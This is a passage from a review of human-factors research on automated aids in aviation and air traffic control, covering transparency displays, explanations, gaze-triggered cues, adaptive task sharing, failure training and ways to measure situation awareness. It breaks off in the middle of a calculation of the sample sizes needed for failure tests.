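In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several places. Even the plain table provided this overview. Seventeen liked the recommendations or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, though seven said the highlights had to make sense. One pilot with continuous support said, "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me".

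Only three pilots asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Designers can answer such questions with a short label, without explaining how the algorithm works.

Some pilots suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after they had made their own choice. One compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer does not simply agree. Zhang and colleagues note that similar delays have reduced over-reliance in other studies, but that people disliked the delays.

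### A side view of climbing and descending traffic

A radar screen shows traffic from above and gives each aircraft's altitude only as a number, so the controller has to imagine whether a climb will take one aircraft through another's path. In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a side view would help. The side view plots altitude against distance along the ground, so the controller can see where a recommended climb or descent would lead.

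Wickens, one of the researchers, describes the combined results of two experiments with 48 participants, all of whom had some air traffic control experience. They used an aid whose advice on resolving conflicts was always right at first, but which then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought the aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants had the side view.

Trapsilawati and colleagues found that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 per cent and reduced workload by 46.4 per cent compared with working by hand. Performance dropped when the aid first failed, but the side view offset the loss by 30 per cent. Taken literally, that means most of the loss remained, although Wickens calls the improvement large. People with the side view also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. An earlier conference paper, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation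 Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017), reported that the aid and the side view helped both novices and professional controllers.

Wickens asks whether transparency could help controllers handle failures without reducing the routine benefits of automation, as a lower degree of automation does. In these experiments, transparency helped with failures and slightly improved routine performance.

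However, the experiments tested a failure that suited the display, because the side view showed the vertical paths participants needed to see to find the mistake. If the aid had been working from a false altitude, a side view based on the same altitude would have repeated the error. Similarly, a clearer picture of the faulty altimeter's reading would not have helped the Turkish Airlines crew near Amsterdam. The experiments also did not include the failure of a less automated aid, so they cannot show whether transparency makes a highly automated aid as safe as a simpler one.

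### MAHALO's explanations and personalised advice

The side view adds information about the traffic. An aid can also explain its advice, or give advice that resembles what the controller would have done. The European Union project MAHALO tested both ideas with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the results for 32 of them, because the data for the other two were faulty.

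The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine traffic and recommended a turn for each conflict. They could accept the turn or change it, and the Swedish group could also reject it. The advice came from one of three sources:

- a personal model based on the controller's own earlier solutions
- a group model trained on the solutions of many controllers
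- an optimising model that ignored their preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little extra flying

The researchers also varied the explanation across three levels. The lowest level showed the recommended heading as a line. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text that explained the solution and gave the distance between the aircraft as they passed.

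Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect, and the results tended slightly in the opposite direction. They suggest this was because the fuller explanations showed the intended passing distance, which controllers could compare with the margin they preferred.

In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimising model's mostly kept its passing distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The pattern is believable, but the groups had only seven or nine people, and seven measures, three levels of explanation and four scenarios allowed 84 comparisons. Of these, 11 gave significant results, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

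If Westin and colleagues are right, the explanations worked even though acceptance did not rise. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, similarly argues that if an aid gives poor advice, a good explanation should make controllers less willing to accept it.

The results for personal advice were mixed. Swedish controllers agreed with it more than with group advice in one scenario, and more than with the optimising model's advice in the other. But in one of the Italian scenarios, controllers agreed more with the optimising model than with the model meant to imitate them.

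The personal models may not have imitated the controllers very well. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, even when the same conflict came up again. The researchers also had too little data to train a separate model for each person, so they built the personal models by hand from whatever patterns they could find. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier project that avoided this problem by giving 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. Those controllers accepted the matching advice more often and responded to it faster.

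Advice that matches a controller's style is not necessarily safer. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another paper from the project, includes a diagram that describes an aid that matches the controller as "doing the right thing", and one that does not as doing something strange. But if a controller had a bad habit, a matching aid would recommend it, and the controller would probably approve. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. MAHALO's measures included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time, but not whether controllers caught dangerous advice.

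### Displays that follow the operator's eyes

The displays described so far help only if the operator looks at the relevant part of the screen. An eye tracker can detect when a controller has not looked at a relevant aircraft, and software can then draw attention to it. An ordinary alert, by contrast, appears whether or not the controller has already seen the problem.

The German Aerospace Center built a prototype for controllers, which Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues describe in *Please have a Look here*. The prototype responds to predicted conflicts and to handovers, in which one controller passes an aircraft to another. If the controller does not look at the aircraft in time, a frame appears around its label. If the controller still does not look, the display adds a semi-transparent spotlight and finally a coloured ring. The marking disappears when the eye tracker registers a look or the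 controller moves the mouse over the label. If the controller then does not deal with the problem, the sequence can start again.

Five Hungarian controllers tried the prototype in Budapest in January 2019. Each worked one simulation with it and one without. During the runs with guidance, the system marked 114 events, 95 of them handovers and 19 conflict alerts. Controllers noticed about two thirds of the events at the first stage, and only nine events reached the third. They took an average of 8.3 seconds to notice a marked event across both types, and 3.1 seconds for conflicts alone.

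On a ten-point scale, the five controllers rated their peak workload at 4.8 on average with guidance and 5.4 without. They rated their average workload at 3.4 in both cases. One measure of situation awareness rose slightly and another fell slightly. All five said afterwards that they preferred having the guidance, though one complained that it sometimes distracted from a problem that needed attention. The developers suggested pausing new markings while a controller works on an important event.

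Ohneiser and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had only five participants. They also recorded noticing times only with guidance, so the results cannot show whether controllers would have noticed the same events later without it. Looking at a problem also doesn't prove that someone has understood it, as the warning experiment by Li and colleagues suggested. The prototype defines a look loosely, counting every aircraft within a few centimetres of the gaze as noticed. One controller zoomed out to a map of all of Europe to see whether a single glance would mark every aircraft as noticed.

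Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested the idea with a control condition and more people. Their participants were 25 students, most with military training. Each student supervised three simulated drones that searched for missiles along a convoy's route, which is a different task from flying or air traffic control. If a student did not look at an important change within three seconds, the system displayed a message, a colour change or a flashing box.

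Each student did the task once with the cues and once without. On average they scored higher with the cues, but the difference appeared only among students who had them second. Those who had the cues first did about equally well in both runs. Practice is a likely reason. It would add to the benefit of the cues for students who had them second and, if the two effects were similar in size, offset it for those who had them first. Because the researchers varied the order, the overall average is still some evidence that the cues helped.

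It is less clear how the cues could have helped, since 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may use information without being aware of it. The students may also have seen the messages but taken them for an ordinary part of the display. The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption, when a reminder of missed changes should have been most useful.

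### Software that checks other software

Designers can give another system part of the job of checking aids, so that the controller doesn't have to check every one. The European Union's AISA project, coordinated from the University of Zagreb, built a system that monitors other automated tools. It stores facts about the traffic in a knowledge graph, a network that records how aircraft, routes and instructions relate to each other. It then uses logical rules to test whether a tool's output agrees with those facts. For example, if a tool predicts a conflict between two aircraft, the system can use the graph to check whether there is one.

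The researchers tested the system in simulations with controllers. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the system reacted to some false outputs that the controllers missed. CORDIS does not report how many errors the system or the controllers caught, or how often the system objected to a correct output.

Controllers were less happy with the way AISA delivered information. It used recorded voice messages, and controllers expect only pilots to speak to them. Some also thought the messages came too early. The project's coordinator, Tomislav Radisic, expects a later version to use a visual display.

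A second system is most useful if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 100 times and the checking system misses one error in ten. If whether it misses an error doesn't depend on the error's cause, one output in 1,000 will be wrong and go undetected. But if half the tool's errors come from faulty data that the checking system also uses, and it misses all of those, the figure rises to about one in 180. Controllers might also check the tool less often because they know another system is checking it.

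### Whether explanations make wrong advice more convincing

A fluent explanation can make wrong advice sound well founded, and reading it takes time. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that explanations often lead people, including experts, to trust a system blindly. They also point out that most of the research used simple tasks and participants without expertise, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be among controllers.

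Whether an explanation helps depends on how it affects operators' acceptance of sound advice and of wrong advice, taken separately. The measure d′, used earlier for alerts, combines the two acceptance rates as z(share of sound advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted). The table compares two kinds of explanation, using invented figures.

| Explanation | Sound advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
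|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 60% | 1.39 |
| Shows the relevant data | 88% | 15% | 2.21 |

The persuasive explanation increases acceptance but makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. The explanation that shows the data slightly reduces acceptance of sound advice and prevents most of the errors. The persuasive version would look better to a developer who measured only how often controllers accepted the advice.

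Explanations of machine-learned aids may also describe the model without giving the controller anything to check. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (Chai, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes a model trained on four months of traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea. The model scores how strongly each aircraft seems to influence another's path, and the researchers show these scores by colouring the aircraft's tracks. In their example, an arriving aircraft's score rose when it took a short cut and moved ahead of another in the landing order.

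A controller might find such a picture helpful, but Chai and colleagues have not tested it with controllers, and they say how to interpret the scores is an open question. The model also leaves out weather and flight procedures. If it highlighted the wrong aircraft, the colours alone would not show the controller why. A plain display of altitudes and planned routes may be a better check, even though it doesn't explain the model.

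The evidence on workload is more encouraging. The side view reduced workload, and MAHALO's controllers did not report significantly more work with fuller explanations. But each MAHALO run included only one conflict, and the simulation paused for questions as soon as the controller had responded. In a busy sector, several conflicts may need attention at once, and traffic keeps moving while the controller reads. CORDIS warns that advice can add to a controller's work, because the controller has to understand it and compare it with their own plan.

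A 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read at four words a second, and in that time the two head-on airliners in the earlier example get 2.7 miles closer. A crew with a TCAS order to climb has even less time and should not stop to examine the reasons. Wickens counts training people before they use an aid as another form of transparency, and it may be the only practical form for the most urgent advice. Pilots can learn in a classroom how the aid works and when it tends to fail, then use that knowledge in the cockpit without reading anything.

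## Task sharing and training that keep operators able to take over

A pilot or controller who takes over from an aid has to know what it was doing and still be able to do the job by hand. Both depend on how much of the work they do while the aid is running and on what they have practised in training.

### Three ways to divide the work

Designers can fix in advance which tasks software does for every flight, or they can give it complete control of some flights and leave the rest to the controller. In adaptive automation, tasks move between the person and the software as conditions change, usually to keep the workload manageable.

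| Division of work | What triggers a change | Who authorises it | How it can confuse the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by task | Nothing in normal operation, only a failure or someone switching the aid off | Designers, in advance | Person and software both act on the same flight, so the operator can lose track of which has done what |
| By flight | A flight enters the sector or becomes more complicated | The controller, or an allocation rule | A conflict can involve one flight of each kind, and it may be unclear who should act |
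| Adaptive | Traffic, the number of tasks, the operator's mental state or poor performance | The operator, or the software if the operator can veto the change | The operator may expect the software to do a task that it has just handed back |

### Giving software whole flights

Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It is developing a system in which software would control the simple flights and controllers would keep the complicated ones. De Rooij (2025) argues in the Delft doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* that this avoids dividing authority over any single flight between software and controller. The arrangement should also help controllers stay in practice, since they would still do the whole job for some of the traffic.

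The division takes away less work than it seems to. If software controls k of a dozen aircraft, the number of pairs that it has entirely to itself, out of 66, is

k(k − 1) / 2

If the software handles six of 12 aircraft, 15 of the 66 possible pairs involve only its flights. Another 15 involve only the controller's flights, and 36 involve one of each. The controller has handed over half the aircraft but is still involved in 51 pairs. It therefore matters a great deal which flights the software gets. An aircraft crossing the sector at an altitude no other aircraft is using belongs to 11 pairs but needs almost no attention in any of them.

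Controllers in de Rooij's experiments seemed to reason in the same way. In the first simulation, they chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the suggestions they were given. Most rejected dividing the work by area, with software handling one sector and the controller another. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with others.

To do that, the software needs to judge how complicated each flight is. In another experiment, de Rooij added single flights to real traffic pictures and asked controllers to rate how complicated each one was. Their ratings differed, but the simplest and most complicated flights stood out reliably, so a centre may not need a separate allocation rule for each controller.

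The last and most realistic experiment compared dividing flights by their interactions with a simpler rule based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the first approach, which was also slightly more efficient. To reduce conflicts between the controller's flights and the software's, de Rooij recommends that the software be able to give the same instructions as a controller and that it follow the same agreements with neighbouring control centres.

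A sudden software failure would be the harder test, because the controller would have to take over six flights at once without having chosen any of their headings or altitudes. These would be the simple flights, which would help, at least for the first few minutes.

### Digital team members

Two controllers who work a sector together can usually predict what the other will do. Psychologists call this a shared mental model, meaning team members' matching expectations about their goals, abilities and likely actions. The German Aerospace Center has looked at teams in which one member is software, because traffic is growing and the number of controllers is limited. In *Synergies in the Skies*, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues (2025) treat a shared mental model as a central issue for these teams, alongside situation awareness.

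A digital controller can be technically correct and still work poorly with a human controller. Suppose the human deliberately delays a descent to keep several landing orders open. Software without information about that plan might treat the instruction as overdue and offer to send it. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) think a controller should refuse the software's help in this situation, among others. They add that expectations are harder to match when a system learns, because its performance can change over time.

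### CODA's rules for delegating tasks

Veyrié and colleagues designed their rules for the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. The rules allow the assistant to help with routine work, such as a change of transponder code or a reminder to pass on standard information. It must not detect or resolve conflicts, or take tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict. For example, it may suggest a speed change to smooth the traffic flow, but the controller must decide on any speed change needed to keep two aircraft apart.

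The assistant works in one of three modes:

| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approves or rejects each recommendation |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over a task and announces it | Can veto the change or take the task back |

Three measures determine the mode: how complex the traffic is, how many routine tasks are waiting, and how much support the controller's mental state suggests is needed. The system rates each measure as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

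S = w₁ × (rating now) + w₂ × (predicted rating)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one, and the highest of the three scores decides whether the mode changes. With equal weights, for example, traffic that is medium now and will soon be high scores 2.5. If the other two scores are lower and designers have set thresholds of 2 for Proactive-Light and 2.75 for Proactive-Strong, the assistant starts recommending tasks but does not take any itself. It returns to Manual only after the score has stayed at or below a lower threshold, perhaps 1.5, for a minimum time. The lower threshold keeps the mode from switching back and forth when the score hovers around 2.

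If a controller is drowsy in light traffic, using the highest score means that the mental-state score alone could raise the level of automation and leave the controller with even less to do. Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that mental state should support an increase when traffic or task load is also high. This is more sensible, but their formula does not include that condition.

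Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If the sensors lose the signal, the assistant drops to a lower mode, which the designers intended as the cautious choice. In heavy traffic, though, a loose electrode could return work to the controller when the controller is already busy.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French aviation university ENAC, took part in the design workshops. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a change, which the two at the final workshop found much too short. They suggested 10 or 15 seconds, and wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant started it. A controller who is busy with something else could miss a five-second window. In the 2025 collision near Washington, the controller took about six seconds to respond to the conflict alert because another radio exchange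 was under way.

The same two controllers wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because an unexpected change could upset their plans. They also recommended using the assistant in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills.

### What happened when controllers tried CODA

The project tested a version of the system with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that, for technical reasons, this version allocated whole flights instead of tasks. A yellow circle marked the flights the AI assistant was handling. At the lower level of autonomy, controllers approved each transfer. At the higher level, the system assigned flights itself and controllers could take them back.

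Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts when traffic peaked. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. A CODA news item does list workload among the improvements, perhaps because it also covers the project's earlier, smaller tests.

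Four people are too few to establish any of these effects. The workload result is still a useful warning, because the system was mainly meant to relieve the controller. Controllers who remain responsible for flights they have handed over will keep checking them. The simulation also did little to test the rules for delegating routine tasks, because it divided the work differently.

### Who should make the switch

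An operator who chooses when to hand over a task knows that the handover has happened. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four computer tasks at once while a program estimated their workload. In some sessions the system forced a change when the estimate indicated that they needed one, and in others the aviators chose when to switch. When they chose, they understood the situation much better across the changes and relied on the automation more appropriately.

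The researchers also varied whether the display showed the automation's state and its reasons. That information increased workload, and aviators understood the situation better without it. An explanation of why the automation has switched on gives someone who is already busy more to read. The side view of traffic described earlier had the opposite effect, probably because it showed controllers something they needed to do their job.

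Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary switching with a plain display and explanations on demand. That seems reasonable for a moderately busy pilot, but a pilot in serious trouble may not have time to notice and accept an offer of help. The experiment was also a laboratory multitasking test that involved no flying.

The benefits of adaptive automation also depend on what triggers it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reviewed 35 experiments that compared adaptive automation with a fixed division of tasks or manual work. The benefits were largest when help was triggered by the operator's state, such as high workload, and smallest and least consistent when it was triggered by poor performance. People may resent a system that takes over after a small mistake they could have corrected, and some worried about when it would next step in.

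Overall, Johnson estimates that adaptive automation reduced workload by 0.50 standard deviations, improved performance by 0.35 and improved the handling of errors and failures by 0.30. These figures look very approximate, because each confidence interval extends exactly 0.25 in both directions, which would be unlikely for three outcomes measured in different sets of studies. The direction of the results is plausible, but the estimates are not a good guide to how much a particular control room would gain.

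### Asking for help before the software reaches its limits

All these systems can still hand a problem to the operator at a bad time. Jonas Lundberg and colleagues propose that software should raise the problem earlier, while the operator still has time to think. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, describes a future control room in which software resolves conflicts and the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. The software prompts the controller with a question and continues once the controller answers, instead of control passing gradually from one to the other.

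In their example, two aircraft at the same altitude will pass less than five miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would take it within 0.8 miles of the next sector, and aircraft normally stay at least 2.5 miles from the boundary. An aircraft 2.5 miles inside the next sector could then be only 3.3 miles away. The turn therefore needs the neighbouring controller's agreement, which the software cannot obtain. A left turn needs no permission but makes the flight longer.

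Nylin and colleagues would have the software explain that the best solution goes 1.7 miles closer to the boundary than the rule allows and that it has detected no conflicting traffic there, then prompt the controller to accept or reject that solution. The controller would only have to decide whether the shorter route is worth a call to the neighbouring sector. If the software only prompted the controller to choose between a left and a right turn, the controller would have to study the traffic to find out why a decision was needed.

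The timing has three limits:

- The software works out the latest moment at which it can use an answer.
- It always leaves the controller a fixed minimum time before that moment.
- It does not ask earlier than a limit that the controller can set, because distant predictions are uncertain and too many early questions would be a burden.

Within that period, the software uses signs such as eye movements to find a moment when the controller is not busy. If it finds none, or the controller does not answer, the software turns the aircraft left, which at worst adds a few miles to the flight.

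This is a good way to handle a choice between two safe options. Nylin and colleagues intend it only for non-critical situations, and leave urgent ones to alarms and backup systems. They also say controllers would not need to monitor the software, but that holds only if the software detects every problem it cannot handle. The automatic throttle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could not have requested help, because its logic did not identify the false altitude as a problem. The researchers worked through their example with scripted traffic and have not tested the idea with controllers.

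### Questions that keep a supervisor involved

A simpler approach is to give supervisors something to think about before anything goes wrong. In a Delft study, *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022), eight staff members and students supervised software that ran a simulated sector. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar picture, and participants had 30 seconds to answer it.

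Some sessions used easier questions about perception and comprehension, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Others used questions about comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm sounded, the software stopped and the participants took control.

Participants rated their workload every two minutes. Their ratings jumped when the software failed, but after the longer period they rose less for those who had been answering the harder questions. Thinking ahead about the traffic may have prepared them for the work. They may also have been working harder already, which would make the jump smaller without making the takeover easier.

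The type of question had no clear effect on how well participants then controlled the traffic. Nobody let two aircraft get too close with either type, and neither the number of instructions nor the share of time with a conflict alert showing differed significantly. With eight participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Every session included questions, so the experiment cannot show whether asking them is better than leaving supervisors alone. The alarm meant that participants did not have to detect the failure themselves.

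Kim and colleagues doubt that the questions would suit a working control room, because they distract controllers from the traffic and give no practice in controlling it. They suggest using the questions to train new controllers, who could watch the software work while the questions draw their attention to what matters.

Real tasks might keep people involved without that drawback. In trials in November 2017, the European project MINIMA measured controllers' brain activity while software managed arriving traffic, and used the measurements to decide when to give them tasks. The project's *Evaluation Results* describes the aim as keeping performance high. MINIMA's approach gives controllers more work when their attention drops, whereas CODA's formula could give a drowsy controller less.

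### What pilots forget when automation does the flying

Keeping pilots involved does not guarantee that they can fly without the automation. Casner and colleagues also tested this in their 2014 study by having the 16 pilots handle some routine and non-routine situations in a 747 simulator with no automation.

The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who thought more about unrelated matters while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

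The study tested each pilot at one point in their career, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost or how quickly. The pattern makes sense, though, because moving the controls to hold a heading is a well-learned physical skill, while a pilot who always has a map display may go years without working out a position unaided. If an airline responded to worries about lost skills by scheduling more hand-flying with the map still on, its pilots would mostly be practising the control skills they had kept.

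Knowledge of the automation seems to matter too. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) gave ten crews of working Airbus A330 pilots a scenario in which their aircraft leaked 5.4 tonnes of fuel an hour over the Atlantic. One of the two fuel computers was already out of service, and when the other failed, the crews had to manage the fuel themselves. Losing the automation also made the leak harder to recognise.

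Crews who knew more about the fuel system and understood its diagnostic procedures performed better, provided they also trusted the automation appropriately. This was a comparison between crews, so the more knowledgeable ones may have been better in other ways. Still, the result gives airlines a reason to test whether teaching pilots more about these systems would help.

### Practising failures that pilots expect

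Pilots practise handling failures regularly, but they often know what is coming. An instructor may announce an engine failure, or the crew may expect one because every session includes one. They then practise the response without having to recognise the problem.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams compared how 18 airline pilots responded to familiar and unexpected presentations of three standard training events: a stall, windshear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues found much the same in their surprise stall experiment, with pilots who had just practised the recovery.

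The two experiments suggest that a pilot's good performance on an announced failure is weak evidence of how the same pilot would handle a real one. Practice with announced failures can still teach the correct response, which is easier to learn when the pilot has nothing else to work out.

### Unexpected and varied practice

In 2018 Landman and colleagues tested a different kind of training on 20 pilots, using an aircraft model that was largely unfamiliar to them. All the pilots practised the same controllability problems. Ten had predictable practice with little variation, while the other ten had less predictable practice in changing circumstances. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but they understood the problem better and performed better in a later surprise scenario that required what they had learned.

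An instructor who judged the two methods by performance during training would therefore have chosen the wrong one. Surprise did not differ significantly between the groups, so the varied practice probably worked by improving the pilots' understanding of the failures rather than by making them harder to surprise. That is encouraging, because no training programme can include every failure. But the groups were small, and the experiment changed predictability and variety together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

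How often failures occur may also affect how well pilots recognise them. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots fly simulated Moon landings at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots practised with failures in half the landings. In the 32 test landings, five pilots had a thruster or radar failure 75 per cent of the time, and the other five had one 25 per cent of the time.

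| Failures during the test | Flying | Failures correctly diagnosed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of landings | Automatic | 93% | 13% |
| 75% of landings | By hand | 92% | 15% |
| 25% of landings | Automatic | 83% | 12% |
| 25% of landings | By hand | 78% | 26% |

The pilots who met more failures were significantly better at telling failures from normal landings (p = 0.048). From the averages in the table, their d′ is about 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the others. Whether the pilots flew by hand made no significant difference. (The paper's text gives the low-frequency group a hit rate of 87.5 per cent, but its table implies about 80.)

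The experiment did not test whether training should include many failures, because all the pilots trained with the same share of failures. During the test, the high-frequency group met 24 failures and the other group met eight, so the high-frequency group had three times as much practice at recognising them. The failures were also in the spacecraft, while the automation worked perfectly.

The result is more useful as a warning about how to assess pilots. A pilot who does well when three landings in four go wrong may do worse when only one in four does, and real failures are far rarer than that. Marquez and Ramirez sensibly recommend testing people at both high and low failure rates. Airlines could do this by adding uneventful flights to simulator sessions, although these are hard to justify because simulator time is expensive.

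None of these training experiments measured how long the benefits lasted. Landman and colleagues tested their pilots after the practice but did not bring them back months later. Johnson likewise found no study of adaptive automation that measured long-term skill retention, and only two that tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference from a fixed division of work, and the other found a slight decline.

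Airline pilots normally return to a simulator every six to 12 months, so an airline could fill part of this gap cheaply. It could train half its pilots with announced failures and half with varied, unexpected ones, then start everyone's next session with a failure neither group has practised.

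## How an aid is tested and what regulators require

Engineers can check an aid's accuracy by running it on recorded traffic and comparing its output with what the aircraft did. Researchers have to use a controller's answers, gaze and actions to infer whether the controller has noticed something.

### Questions while the simulation is frozen or running

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask participants questions such as which aircraft are climbing. They then compare the answers with the true state of the traffic. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, describe the technique as direct and objective because it does not rely on people's opinions of their own awareness. But the freezes interrupt the task, researchers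 can hardly use them in real operations, and the questions may test memory instead of awareness.

The Atlanta controllers who watched recordings remembered few aircraft speeds once their screens went blank, but a working screen would have shown every speed on a label. Controllers who don't memorise speeds may be saving effort, so a low score for speed is weak evidence that they would miss a conflict.

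The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem by leaving the displays on. A researcher asks a question while the participant is working and times the answer, as Willems and Truitt did by telephone. A quick answer suggests that the participant knew the fact or knew where to find it, but it does not show that they would have looked without being asked. A controller who can find an altitude in two seconds may still miss a conflict because nothing prompted them to check the altitude.

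The questions can also change the awareness they are meant to measure, which researchers call reactivity. A controller asked which of two converging aircraft is higher will look at both, and may notice a conflict they would otherwise have missed. Kim and colleagues used similar questions deliberately in the Delft study of prompts, to keep supervisors thinking about the traffic. To measure reactivity, researchers need a comparison group that does the same work without questions.

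*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) examines this problem in inexperienced participants. Beginners probably learn more than professionals do from a hint about where to look, so the study cannot establish how much the questions change an experienced controller's scan.

### What an eye tracker can and cannot show

Eye tracking doesn't require asking people questions, but it records only where they look, not what they take in. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, tried to overcome this limitation by combining gaze data with the instructions that people gave.

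The participants were 24 university students with an hour's practice. Each controlled simulated traffic in six 16-minute scenarios. The busiest scenario began with two scripted conflicts, one between two aircraft that would break the separation minimum after 140 seconds and one among three that would break it after 240 seconds.

| | Two-aircraft conflict | Three-aircraft conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who solved it | 8 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
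| Average time looking at the aircraft, if solved | 35.7 s | 68.6 s |
| Average time looking at the aircraft, if not solved | 16.1 s | 81.5 s |
| Average number of instructions, if solved | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| Average number of instructions, if not solved | 0.06 | 0.73 |

(The paper's text says that 11 students solved the second conflict, but the averages fit 13.)

Navia and colleagues conclude that most students who failed to solve the two-aircraft conflict had not detected it, while those who failed to solve the three-aircraft conflict had detected it but could not plan a solution. An aid would therefore help the first group by alerting them to the conflict, and the second by recommending a solution.

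The explanation fits the numbers, but nobody asked the students what they had noticed. Those who failed to solve the two-aircraft conflict still looked at its aircraft for 16 seconds in total, long enough to see that the two were converging. Those who solved it may have looked longer because they had already noticed the problem. The conflicts also overlapped in time, so fewer students may have solved the two-aircraft conflict, which was supposed to be easy, because the three-aircraft one left them little attention for it.

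The same recordings gave an estimate of workload, because students blinked less and their pupils widened slightly when traffic was heavy. According to the paper's abstract, these measures explained up to 94 per cent of the variation in workload. That figure appears to come from the correlation between blinks and workload ratings, which was −0.94. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, or 88 per cent, and the correlation was based on only six averages, one for each scenario. A workload measure also does not show which aircraft someone has overlooked.

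### One surprise per participant

An airline or control centre needs to know whether the operator will catch a problem in time, and performance after a failure is the closest measure of that. It does not show why someone succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an experienced person may perform well despite poor awareness. For example, a controller might turn an aircraft to fit it into a landing order and thereby resolve a conflict they had never noticed.

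The larger difficulty is that a first-failure trial can surprise each participant only once. Until the failure, the participant has seen the aid get everything right, as a controller might after months of using a reliable one. Afterwards, the participant knows the aid can fail and will probably check it more often. A second failure therefore tests how people supervise an aid they already doubt. That result is useful, but researchers cannot pool it with the first.

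Changing the traffic does not solve this. In *Preventing Scenario Recognition in Human-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Control Research*, De Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2023) found 20 studies that described how repeated scenarios were disguised. Fifteen of these rotated the traffic picture. They then looked at eye movements from ten professional controllers at Maastricht who had seen five still pictures of traffic three times each, in versions rotated, mirrored or shifted in altitude.

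None of the controllers said afterwards that they had recognised whole scenarios, though some had recognised particular conflicts. But the disguise may have changed how they searched. There were three versions of each of the five pictures, and no controller looked first at the same aircraft in all three versions for more than three pictures. Two controllers did not do so for any picture. If people find an aircraft later because it has moved to another part of the screen, researchers comparing two aids could mistake that delay for an effect of the aid. The size of this effect is uncertain because the pictures had only four aircraft each and no picture was repeated without a disguise. Participants will also remember that the aid failed last time, however good the disguise is.

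### How many participants a failure test needs

Suppose that 12 controllers each meet one unexpected failure and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, the probability that n people all catch the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

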